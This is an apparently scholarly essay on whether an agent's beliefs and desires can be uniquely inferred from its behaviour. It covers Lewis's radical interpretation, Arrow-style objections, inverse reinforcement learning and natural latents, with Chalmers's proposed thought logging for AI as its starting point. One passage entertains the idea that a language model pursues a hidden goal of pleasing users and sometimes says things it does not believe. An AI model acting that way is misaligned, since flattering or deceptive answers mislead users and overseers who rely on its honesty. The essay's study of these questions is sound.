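### Keeping a log of an AI system's thoughts

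The philosopher David Chalmers wants interpretability research to go beyond mechanisms and identify what a system believes, wants and intends. In his paper on propositional interpretability, he proposes *thought logging* as a guiding aim. A thought log would translate what goes on inside an AI system into a running list of its attitudes, such as "believes that the file is missing" or "wants to finish the report". The log would help people judge whether a system is trustworthy, since that seems to depend on what it believes and wants.

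*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, applies Quine's and Davidson's arguments to Chalmers's proposal and objects that there may be no unique log to recover. If a system's attitudes are whatever the best rationalizing interpretation assigns to it, and several incompatible interpretations are equally good, then the log's contents depend on choices made by whoever set it up. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this view of attitudes or defend constraints strict enough to rule out all but one interpretation.

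Alice's program illustrates the objection. One log might read "believes she will probably win; wants to win", and another "believes she will probably lose; wants to lose". Both are faithful to the code. But the objection is weaker than it sounds, because a mild constraint is enough to exclude the second log, namely that good cards don't normally cause people to expect to lose. The objection has more force in cases like Mara's tired evenings, where two logs could satisfy every ordinary constraint and still differ on whether she wants to exercise. Nobody has yet shown how common such cases are in AI systems. The counts from tiny networks concern logic gates, and a real log would have to fit much more evidence.

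### Attitudes without a look inside

Some philosophers think the inside of a system matters much less than this. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behavior is well explained by supposing that it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this view to test the idea that a language model, like a library, only passes on what people have written. They argue that this idea can account for most of the new text that models produce, but not for cases in which a model invents a name for a new thing. The name can't get its reference from the training data, which never used it for that thing. The model's ability to name things is easy to explain if it has beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationism doesn't require any particular neuron to correspond to any of these attitudes, or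 the model to be conscious.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare interpretationism with *representationalism*, which says that having beliefs and desires requires internal states that represent the world and play the right causal role. They think that language models clearly have internal representations. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then tell from its activations what was on each square of the board, with an error rate of 1.7%. But they think it is still an open question whether language models have beliefs and desires. AI agents now carry out long plans, which looks like pursuing a goal, but models also behave very differently when someone rewords a request slightly.

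Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to reconcile this instability with real desires. Each conversation may create a new agent with its own goals, so that one wants to write a poem and the next wants to win at chess. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the conversations, and the model may sometimes say things it doesn't believe. Both accounts can fit the same conversations, but they differ on whether the model is lying.

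An interpretationist has to choose between rival interpretations by asking which better explains the behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better off, because we have complete access to the insides of a language model. But researchers looking for a desire to please the user would have to recognize it and distinguish it from a mere prediction of what the user would like to hear.

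## What assumptions do interpreters use, and are they normative?

The reversed reading of Alice's poker program looks silly only because we assume that good cards don't make a player expect to lose. Philosophers have tried to list the assumptions like this that people use to interpret one another, and computer scientists have had to write such assumptions into programs that infer what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative. Whether a given assumption is normative depends on its content and on whether evidence could replace it.

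### Lewis's six principles

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six principles for the task. Applied to Mara, they would require the following.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Mara believes and wants what she ought to, by the interpreter's standards, given the life she has led |
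| Rationalization | Her beliefs and desires give her good reasons for what she does |
| Truthfulness | She and the people she talks to try to say what is true, and expect this of one another |
| Generativity | The meanings of her sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules |
| Manifestation | What she is disposed to say normally expresses what she believes |
| Triangle | Her beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in her language or in ours |

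Lewis preferred to start by using charity and rationalization to settle a person's beliefs and desires, treating speech at that stage as just more behavior. He would then use truthfulness and generativity to work out what the person's sentences mean. So he would decide what Mara wants mostly by charity and rationalization.

Davidson looked for an interpretation on which a person mostly believes truths and loves the good. Lewis thought it more charitable to attribute to her the mistakes the interpreter would have made in her place. He suggested that the same way of learning from experience should lead both people to roughly the beliefs they hold, given their different evidence. The same basic values, combined with each person's beliefs, should also yield roughly that person's desires. Lewis asked only for an approximate match because upbringing changes people, for instance by teaching some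 of them to like raw eel.

One objection is that this makes the interpreter's own opinions the standard. Lewis replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The reply is fair, but it doesn't make interpreters agree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that three people with different evidence, beliefs and basic desires will interpret the same person differently, even if each does so charitably. A flatmate who runs in all weathers may find it charitable to suppose that Mara wants to exercise every evening, while one who values rest may find reading B more charitable.

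Rationalization, which Lewis spelled out as maximizing expected utility, seems to favor B, because on reading A Mara's tired evenings break the rule.

### Near enough to rational

Many philosophers have concluded that Lewis wanted interpreters to make people out to be as rational as possible. Elliott calls this a myth and traces it mainly to how Lewis presented his ideas in 1974.

In Lewis's later work, the main constraints are *principles of fit*, which connect mental states with their typical causes and effects. A state is an intention to raise one's hand, for example, only if it typically makes the hand go up. Since several interpretations may fit equally well, Lewis added *principles of humanity*, which favor attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the person's life. He thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud, wanted for no further reason, would be unintelligible.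 (He also counted against interpretations that fill a person's head with oddly gerrymandered concepts.)

The standard of rationality here is modest. Lewis held that, on the common-sense view, people are imperfect and only near enough to rational. An interpreter who portrayed someone as more rational than people usually are would therefore be making a mistake. Elliott distinguishes two ways a person can fall short of the ideal. She may have the ordinary failings we expect of people, or her mental states may have stopped working in the normal way.

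On this standard, the fact that Mara never fails on reading B is no longer decisive. We ordinarily expect people to have lapses, and giving up a plan when tired is a familiar one. But people also commonly want to rest when tired, so near-enough rationality doesn't establish reading A either.

Lewis made another change that could help the flatmate. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he withdrew the idea that an interpreter should consider Karl by himself. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a certain number is in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stops that state from doing its usual job, we still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in that model. Similarly, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that is a desire for fame in people generally, even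 if an interpreter who studied only Karl would never guess it.

In Mara's scan, her brain computes 8 for exercise, and a fatigue signal then cuts it to 2. Suppose that in nearly everyone else, the state recorded as 8 leads people to make plans and regret breaking them, but an injury has cut this connection in Mara. On Lewis's view, that state is still a desire to exercise. Facts about other people can therefore bear on what she wants, even when all the facts about her own behavior leave it open. The flatmate would have to decide whom to compare her with, since the same state might play a different role in people with her injury. Lewis admitted that we have no rule that always settles which group to compare someone with.

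### When the principles disagree

Lewis expected that sometimes no interpretation would satisfy every principle perfectly and several compromises would be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He was much less willing to accept that two quite different interpretations might both satisfy all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that we had not yet found all the principles. This makes his view hard to refute, because any proven tie would be a reason to look for another principle.

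Hattiangadi (2014), in *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, argued that adding principles won't help. In her model, each principle ranks all possible interpretations of a person from best to worst. Every principle proposed so far gives the wrong answer when used alone. Charity, for instance, fails because nobody is perfectly rational or knows everything, so some interpretation is always more charitable than the correct one. The interpreter therefore has to combine the rankings, which creates a new problem.

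Suppose Mara is rested on seven evenings out of ten. She often says that she wants the same thing every evening and that she wishes she had gone running. Her flatmate would happily watch television every night. He considers A, B and a third reading, C, on which Mara wants television every evening but guilt drives her to exercise when she is rested. (C is the negative of A with a more familiar explanation.) He ranks the three by how rational they make her choices, how well they agree with what she says, and how closely her wants would resemble his own. The last criterion is a crude form of charity.

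| Principle | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices are rational | B (no failures) | A (3 evenings in 10) | C (7 evenings in 10) |
| Her remarks are true | A (both remarks) | C (the first remark) | B (neither) |
| Her wants are like his | C (every evening) | B (tired evenings) | A (never) |

If each principle has one vote, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two to one. Whichever reading he picks, another does better on two of his three principles.

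This problem extends beyond majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the last century that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions in every case. These include that no single voter always gets its way, and that the choice between two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Hattiangadi considers several ways around the theorem, argues that none makes sense for interpretation, and concludes that no one could work out what a person means, believes and wants in this way.

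The flatmate could try to avoid this problem by considering the sizes of differences as well as rankings, since three failures in ten are much less bad than seven. But he would then need to decide how bad a lapse is compared with an untrue remark, and nothing he could observe about Mara would settle that.

Elliott replies that Hattiangadi has chosen the wrong voters. In a later version of the model, one voter represents how well a person's beliefs match the evidence she has had, and another represents how well her attitudes explain what she does. Neither covers what she would have done if her evidence had been different. Yet someone who never meets a clown may still be afraid of clowns, because he would run away if he met one. For Lewis, a single causal role connects evidence to behavior, so an interpreter can't assess the two separately. Elliott would accept a vote between fit and humanity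 as long as humanity is used only to choose among interpretations that fit equally well.

In Arrow's terms, that makes fit a dictator. This is a serious objection in an election because voters have interests, but principles of interpretation have none. So I think Elliott's reply succeeds against the appeal to Arrow's theorem. However, judging fit raises the hard question again. To say which reading of Mara fits best, an interpreter still has to decide how many lapses are normal and how much her remarks count, and Lewis only sketched the principles for deciding this.

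### Assumptions written into programs

A programmer has to specify an interpreter's assumptions precisely. The most common choice in inverse reinforcement learning is the noisy softmax planner. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this model explains several datasets of human behavior better than perfect rationality does, but systematic mistakes mislead an observer who assumes it.

Suppose reading A is correct, and exercise is worth 1 more than television to Mara on a tired evening. An observer who assumes softmax noise expects her to watch television by mistake about 27% of the time. If he sees her watch it ten tired evenings in a row, he calculates that the probability of this was about 2 in a million if exercise is worth 1 more to her, and about 4% if television is worth 1 more. He concludes that she prefers television, at odds of 22,000 to 1. He becomes more confident in this mistaken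 conclusion each time she gives in.

One remedy is to include the bias in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who used Bayesian inference to infer people's preferences together with biases such as *hyperbolic discounting*. Hyperbolic discounters are much more impatient about short delays than about long ones. A standard formula divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience.

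Suppose that television is worth 6 to Mara immediately, that exercise is worth 10 through how she feels the next day, and that *k* = 1 with delays in days. On the evening itself, exercise is worth 10/2 = 5, so she watches television. A week earlier, television is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and exercise 10/9 = 1.11, so she signs up for a class that she later skips. An agent that discounted by a constant factor β per day would never change its mind like this, because it would compare 10β with 6 on the evening itself and the same two numbers, both multiplied by β⁷, a week before. The observer can therefore learn from her sign-ups and absences that her impatience is hyperbolic, provided that her wants have stayed the same.

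The conclusion depends heavily on that proviso. Mara may instead have changed her mind, wanting exercise on the day she signed up and rest on the day of the class. Even an observer who is sure that she discounts hyperbolically still has to assume that 10 and 6 reflect her real wants, rather than the 5 and 6 that govern her choice that evening. Allowing for false beliefs also requires an assumption. If Mara walks to a gym that closed last week, an observer can take this as a sign that she wants to exercise only if he assumes she didn't know it had closed.

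There are hundreds of known biases, so a programmer can't easily list them all. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, a flexible planner with many adjustable parameters starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behavior of a systematically biased agent. The approach assumed that the real planner was close to a noisily rational one and that some of the learning was supervised, which required examples of the planner at work. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. Starting near noisy rationality addresses their theorem by excluding the planner that always does what the agent likes least, and supervision addresses it by providing information that a record of behavior doesn't contain. But to supervise a program that was learning Mara's planner, someone would need cases in which they already knew what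 she wanted.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires someone to state in advance an upper limit on how far each person's behavior falls short of the best possible. The program then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit, without modeling the errors.

One gardener spends half her time watering and half weeding, and another spends half watering and half mowing. The three tasks have scores that add up to 1, and each gardener falls at most ½ short of the best. If only weeding mattered, the second gardener would earn nothing and fall short by 1, so the program rejects that possibility. Likewise, the first gardener would earn nothing if only mowing mattered, so the program rejects that too. The possibility that only watering matters survives, since each gardener would then fall short by exactly ½.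 Neither gardener is close to optimal, but their behavior together rules out more than either's does alone. A method that learns from rankings could learn nothing from them, because they are equally good.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can never enlarge the set of surviving reward functions, and that if the people vary enough, the set can come close to the right one even if nobody behaves nearly optimally. They also construct cases in which methods based on noise or on rankings remain wrong by a fixed amount, however accurate their own method becomes. But some uninformative functions always survive, such as the one that scores everything equally, and Kim and colleagues need further rules to avoid them.

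Changing their limit moves the outcome between two results discussed earlier. Suppose again that Mara is rested on seven evenings in ten, and that the better option each evening is worth 1 more than the other.

| Reading | Average shortfall per evening |
|---|---|
| B | 0 |
| Empty | 0 |
| A | 0.3 |
| Negative of A | 0.7 |
| Negative of B | 1 |

A limit of 0 gives the perfect planner that Ng and Russell assumed, and rules out A. A limit of 1 allows every reading, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A limit of ½ is a mild assumption about rationality, but it excludes both of the readings on which Mara mostly does what she doesn't want, leaving A and B. Any limit strict enough to exclude A but keep B would amount to assuming that she gives in to tiredness on fewer than three evenings in ten.

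*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if someone's average loss shrinks toward zero, a simple method can reveal her favorite option. A program that recommends films to someone who is still trying out genres can assume that her most recent choice is her favorite. Its total loss will then be at most 1 more than hers, on a scale where a single bad choice adds at most 1 to the loss. The method works without identifying which of her early choices were mistakes. But it can't do much better than she does, and it wouldn't suit Mara on reading A, because she never learns from the mistake she makes every tired evening.

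### Why do people agree about one another?

People interpret one another without any of these programs, and their judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

Experimental evidence suggests that people agree at least in simple cases. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked them what it was heading for. A model that treated the figure as a roughly rational planner predicted their average answers well. But the figure had no bad habits, so agreement about where it was going doesn't show that people would agree about Mara's tired evenings. The studies of gambles and of Americans and Indians that Armstrong and Mindermann cite suggest that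 people agree about what is rational in some cases but not others.

The inference from agreement to shared assumptions seems sound, because observers who start with no assumptions and see only behavior have no reason to settle on the same reading. The claim that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation is less secure. A child sees what people do, but she also hears adults explain it. If her father says "Your brother didn't mean it, he's just tired," she learns a rule about tiredness by being told. She also knows something from her own experience about what it is like to be tired and to want something.

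However, upbringing doesn't explain where the rule first came from, since the father must have got it from somewhere. Evolution could have provided the starting point. Natural selection may have favored people who predicted their neighbors well, but that alone couldn't have favored A over its negative, since both predict the same behavior. Selection could also have favored a way of thinking that gives good predictions quickly and from little evidence. Assuming that people pursue familiar goals fairly sensibly probably does that better than assuming that they reliably pursue what they hate. Selection could also have favored people whose help others welcomed.

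If people acquired their assumptions in roughly this way, that explains why they agree, but a whole species could still share a mistaken assumption about itself. This will worry someone who thinks of a want as a hidden quantity in the head more than someone who thinks facts about wants are partly determined by how people ordinarily ascribe them.

### Which assumptions could evidence replace?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They compare a person's reward function to what ought to be, and her behavior to what is.

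A good objection to this comparison is that what Mara wants is a fact about her. Her flatmate could learn that she wants a cigarette without concluding that she ought to have one. Inferring her wants from her behavior looks more like diagnosing a disease from symptoms, and a doctor who assumes that flu is more common than malaria isn't making a value judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition is open to this objection because it covers beliefs about which reward functions are likely as well as beliefs about what is approximately rational. In their defense, doctors learned how common the diseases are from blood tests, and nobody has a test for wants that doesn't already involve interpreting someone. Their term covers at least three different things, and evidence affects each differently.

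Some of the assumptions are empirical claims about the human mind, for example that people are impatient about short delays or that tiredness distorts their expectations. Evidence can replace many of these. Suppose researchers put tired people on treadmills and found that they nearly always felt better afterward than they had expected. If Mara's fatigue also makes her expect to feel worse than she will, this supports reading A. Some scientists hope to predict human biases more generally by treating them as the best that a mind with limited computing power could do in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in theory tell us which planners to expect, but would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they aren't.

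The treadmill result supports A only if a choice that rests on a false forecast counts as a mistake. That is a standard of rationality, and no further fact about Mara's fatigue would establish it. Lewis nevertheless thought such standards were a matter of fact. In a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis called the distinction between more and less rational "descriptive!" As a functionalist, he identified a desire by its causal role, and he thought common sense contains a theory of these roles. Elliott compares people's grasp of this theory to their tacit knowledge of grammar. A linguist can report that English speakers reject "She go running yesterday" without telling anyone how to speak. Similarly, an interpreter can report that people count acting on a false forecast as a mistake, and apply this standard to Mara whether or not he approves of it.

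This seems right about many standards, and calling those "normative" is misleading. We can learn from evidence which standards people use, although it would be evidence about how people ascribe wants, not about Mara. The approach fails where people's standards differ or don't cover the case. Lewis himself expected few definite answers from common sense about unusual cases, since there is no point in preparing for problems that will rarely arise. If people are evenly divided over whether a tired person who stays in has lapsed, the flatmate has no shared answer to report, and any standard he adopts will be his own.

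Other assumptions are choices about which part of a person to serve. One example is the choice between Mara's plans and her enjoyment, which neither facts about the mechanism in her brain nor a survey of ordinary usage could settle. Two flatmates could agree on every fact about her, and on what to call each part of her mind, and still disagree about whether to hide the remote control. Their disagreement is plainly normative, but it is no longer about how to interpret her. Her flatmate could ask her which part to serve, but she might tell him to hold her to her plans when she is rested and to leave her alone when she is tired.

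## Can the natural structure of the world single out one interpretation?

So far, only the interpreter's views about how rational people are, or what they could sensibly want, have ruled out odd readings of Mara. The structure of the world might rule some out too. Rabbits resemble one another more than the things in a random heap do, and perhaps an interpretation is better when the thoughts it attributes to people group things by such real resemblances. Lewis developed this idea in reply to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam.

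### Putnam's challenge

The shifted scheme for Ada, Ben and Cy changed what every word referred to without changing which sentences were true. Putnam pointed out that by reassigning words we can also make false sentences true. Ada and Ben are asleep and Cy is awake, but suppose a doctor believes that only Cy is asleep. If we let his word "sleeps" apply only to Cy, he is right. If he also believes that sleepers have their eyes closed, we can let "has closed eyes" apply only to Cy, and so on for the rest of his beliefs. We can do this for any consistent theory, provided the world contains enough things.

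Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reads Putnam as arguing that nothing ties words to things except our intention that our theory be true. On this view, some assignment of things to words will always make the theory true, so a theory that passed every possible test could not be false.

One reply is that the doctor's word is connected to people who are asleep because they caused him to learn it. Putnam called this reply "just more theory", because if we add the sentence "words refer to what causes us to use them", we can reinterpret "causes" too. Lewis answered that a correct interpretation has to respect the causal connection itself, not just make a sentence about it true. Similarly, a bus company can't obey a law requiring licensed drivers by redefining "licensed" as "wearing a hat". Lewis wrote that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another", granting that a skeptic can always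 ask what fixes the meaning of the words in his answer, and so can never be made to concede, even if the answer is true.

### Green and grue

Lewis doubted that the missing constraint was causal, and looked for it in the things we refer to. In the loosest sense of "property", the members of any group share one, even if it is only the property of belonging to that group. Three people form eight groups, counting the empty one, and fifty people form more than a quadrillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes Lewis as writing, "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". He held that only a few properties mark real similarities, and called these *natural*.

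His usual contrast comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something *grue* if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, but two grue things may look nothing alike.

Lewis thought that physics discovers the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these have to be. Being silver is more natural than being metal, which is more natural than being green, which is more natural than being grue. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if the things and properties it assigns to people's words are more natural. The doctor's "sleeps" should therefore apply to people who are asleep, and he is wrong about Cy.

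Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how this counts against schemes like the one for the table. "Sits on the left of a sleeper" takes slightly longer to define than "sleeps", so naturalness favors the ordinary scheme. But other considerations can outweigh naturalness. For example, "grue" means grue because we explicitly defined it that way.

Lewis admitted in a footnote that Quine's rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem little if any less natural than rabbits. His proposal therefore excludes wild interpretations of a foreign language but may not settle what "gavagai" refers to. He thought a sensible realist could accept that.

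### From words to wants

Putnam's argument was about language, but Lewis argued at the end of *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that beliefs and desires face the same threat. He called two possible worlds equivalent if a person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. If an interpreter swaps equivalent worlds throughout an account of that person's beliefs and desires, the new account will fit her as well as the old one.

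Suppose Nora sends money every month to a charity meant to feed people in a country she will never visit. She will never find out what happens to them, and any letter or photograph she receives could reach her whether the charity feeds them or secretly takes their food. On the ordinary reading, she wants them fed and is 90% confident that her money feeds them. If we swap each world where the charity feeds them with a matching world where it takes their food, we get a malicious reading, on which she wants their food taken and is 90% confident that her money helps take it.

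| If Nora gives | Probability (ordinary) | Value to her (ordinary) | Probability (malicious) | Value to her (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money feeds people | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The money takes their food | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected value of giving | | 0.9 | | 0.9 |

If not giving is worth ½ on both readings, Nora should give on both. New evidence won't distinguish the readings either, because each world contains the same evidence as its partner. A letter that makes the ordinary Nora more confident that people are eating makes the malicious Nora more confident, by the same amount, that they aren't.

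*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) works out Lewis's brief sketch in detail, using the example of a man who strikes a seesaw so that the banknotes on the far end will fly within reach. He may believe the world is normal and want money in it, or he may believe it is normal only within a few hundred miles of him and want money in a world like that. Williams found that the argument works on one theory of rational choice but fails on the theory Lewis preferred, though he describes ways to extend it.

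Swapped worlds are one reason Lewis added principles of humanity, which rely partly on natural properties, to his principles of fit. Under these principles, we should interpret people as expecting emeralds to be green rather than grue. We should interpret them as wanting a long life, rather than wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

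He applied the same idea to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. *Quaddition* is like addition, except that it gives the answer 5 when any of the numbers is above some limit. Someone who has never met a number above the limit has always given the answers that quaddition requires. Lewis thought that she intends to add unless something she says or thinks counts in favor of quadding, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction".

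Naturalness is a good answer to the puzzle about arithmetic, but I don't think it helps with Nora. Being fed and going hungry are about equally natural. The malicious reading is implausible because we also presume that people don't generally want strangers to starve, and Lewis did say that charity includes more than a preference for natural contents.

Naturalness does not clearly favor either reading of Mara. Under reading A, she wants exercise every evening, which seems simpler than wanting exercise when rested and television when tired. But we could also describe reading B as wanting to do whatever suits her energy, which has no exception in it, while reading A needs an exception in her planner. To choose between the readings, the flatmate would have to weigh the simplicity of Mara's wants against the simplicity of her planner, and Lewis was vague about how to do this.

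### How much work does naturalness do?

*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) argues that Lewis never held the view many philosophers attributed to him, that each word refers to the most natural property that roughly fits its use, and that he could have dropped naturalness without much loss. Lewis held that the meanings of sentences come from conventions about when to utter them, which depend on what people believe and intend. Naturalness matters mainly for interpreting those beliefs and intentions, and Schwarz doubts that it is essential even there. He imagines interpreting someone who orders mushroom soup as wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. We can reject this interpretation because people don't have such desires, without any theory of which properties are natural. Naturalness also can't explain why Lewis found a craving for a saucer of mud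 unintelligible, since mud is no less natural than soup.

Schwarz also objects that magnetism would give words secret meanings. Some people think that "fish" never applied to whales, even when everyone called them fish, because the word always picked out the most natural class close to how people used it. Schwarz doubts this, but says that if it is true, it is because speakers meant "fish" to apply only to biologically similar animals. If so, the woman with the picture book was relying on a convention she shared with other speakers, not on magnetism.

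Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, takes a middle position, on which naturalness matters because it affects what is reasonable to believe. He thinks interpretation depends on the kind of naturalness that makes it reasonable to infer from observed cases to new ones, which differs from naturalness by the standards of physics. Being green is not very natural by the standards of physics, yet after seeing a few green emeralds we can reasonably expect the next to be green. Being an electron is highly natural by those standards, but we couldn't reasonably infer one electron's mass from another's unless we already knew that electrons were a natural kind. We don't interpret someone who says "All emeralds are green" as believing that they are all grue, because her evidence wouldn't justify that belief.

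Weatherson discusses a case in which naturalness alone gives the wrong answer. Williams had pointed out that we could interpret ordinary English as describing a mathematical structure. On that interpretation, "The beer is in the fridge" is true and its words refer to very natural parts of the structure. Weatherson replies that people act on what they hear. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge, and a belief about a mathematical structure wouldn't give him a reason to go there.

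If Weatherson is right, the structure of the world affects interpretation only through a standard of reasonable belief, so Lewis's proposal gives less independent help than it seems to. Weatherson even allows that the relevant naturalness might depend on how people actually generalize. In that case, an interpreter who favors "green" over "grue" as an interpretation would be relying partly on a fact about people. Elliott goes further and treats naturalness as one presumption among several, and mostly a distraction from the rest of Lewis's theory.

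In his 2011 paper, Williams instead reads the proposal as a way of measuring simplicity. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalizations in the simplest and most informative true description of the world. But any theory can be stated in one short sentence if we invent a word that applies to things exactly when the theory is true. Lewis blocked this by requiring the description's basic words to name perfectly natural properties. Williams thinks that applying the same measure to theories of what words mean explains why naturalness should matter to reference.

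As noted earlier, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and Lewis's proposal would make that choice for us. An interpreter would measure the length of each planner-reward pair in a language whose basic words name natural properties, so no one could invent a language in which a favored account of Mara was very short. But we still wouldn't know whether such a language has a shorter expression for choosing the highest score or for choosing the lowest, and Mara's preferred option depended on that.

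Chalmers suggests in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that we may not need naturalness or a presumption about reasonable wants to deal with swapped worlds. He proposes that perception has its content independently, for instance because of what it evolved to detect. If we can see that two things are a meter apart, and thought can take over this content, we can also think about things 200 meters away that we can't see. Similarly, Nora has seen people eat and seen people go hungry. If those experiences fix what her thoughts about food mean, her thought that strangers will be fed can't be the thought that they will starve. This seems to me a better reply to the malicious reading than naturalness is. It doesn't help with Mara, though, because A and B agree about what exercise is.

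### Latents that two observers must share

Lewis left it to physics to discover the natural properties, and nobody has defined wanting in terms of mass and charge. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical account of natural concepts that doesn't start from physics. They begin with the problem, which they trace to Quine, that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures.

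Two hypothetical observers, Priya and Sam, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, called a *latent*, and their latents may differ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Priya can be sure that her latent is a function of Sam's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

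Their answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ. The first is *mediation*, which says that the parts are independent given the latent:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).

So once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other. The second is *redundancy*, which says that we can recover the latent from either part alone:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

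A latent that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. We can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more from the details of one chunk about a distant one.

Not every pair of related things has a natural latent. Suppose a shop sends each customer two parcels, wrapped both in red paper or both in blue, and puts a randomly chosen toy in each. The color is a natural latent, since either parcel reveals it and the parcels are otherwise unrelated. Suppose instead that two witnesses report whether a traffic light was red, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Their reports agree 82% of the time. The light's true color explains why, but we can't recover it with certainty from one report. No other variable works either, because one report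 never tells us anything certain about the other. In general, an exact natural latent exists if and only if there is some fact that each part reveals with certainty and that makes the two parts independent once it is known.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. In the exact case, suppose the two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, are independent given Sam's latent, and Priya can recover her latent from either part. Once the value of Sam's latent is fixed, what Priya calculates from *X*₁ is independent of what she calculates from *X*₂. But she gets the same result both times, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So Sam's latent determines hers.

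It follows that if Priya's latent is natural, she can work it out from any latent Sam might use that also makes the parts independent. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Sam could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once we know *X*₁ we can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Priya would then have to be able to recover her latent from *X*₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from *X*₂ alone. If Priya's and Sam's latents are both natural, each determines the other.

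### Two thousand flips of one coin

The conditions almost never hold exactly in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far they fail. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits, and seeing either part alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent, then knowing the mediating latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one.

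In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average.

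A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol will be in doubt about the winning side only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of the range. In those cases she has about one bit of uncertainty, as before a fair toss, so her average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the bias then determines the winning side to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is at most about 0.06 bits, because the bias is at least as good a guide to the first batch as the second batch is.

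The bias is approximately a natural latent, because the batches are independent once we know the bias, and either batch gives a close estimate of it. The winning side is not a natural latent, because the batches are still related once we know that heads won. If the first batch had 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, not 600.

### What two batches of evenings share

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss preferences, and the application to Mara is my own inference. Suppose she is a little unpredictable, and exercises on 90% of her rested evenings and 10% of her tired ones. If we split six years of evenings into two three-year batches and her habits don't change, the batches are independent given these two percentages, and either one is enough to estimate both to within about three percentage points. So her tendencies are approximately a natural latent, like the coin's bias.

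However, her tendencies are her policy, and they don't include a division into wants and lapses. A noisy version of either reading, A or B, also makes the batches independent, since it implies the same tendencies. In line with the theorem, anyone who accepts either reading can work out her policy, but nobody can recover the reading from the policy. An observer who starts out thinking A and B are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty about them. The observer still has it after three years of evenings, and more evenings wouldn't reduce it. Her evenings are therefore enough to make a policy natural but not a planner-reward pair, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's result in different terms.

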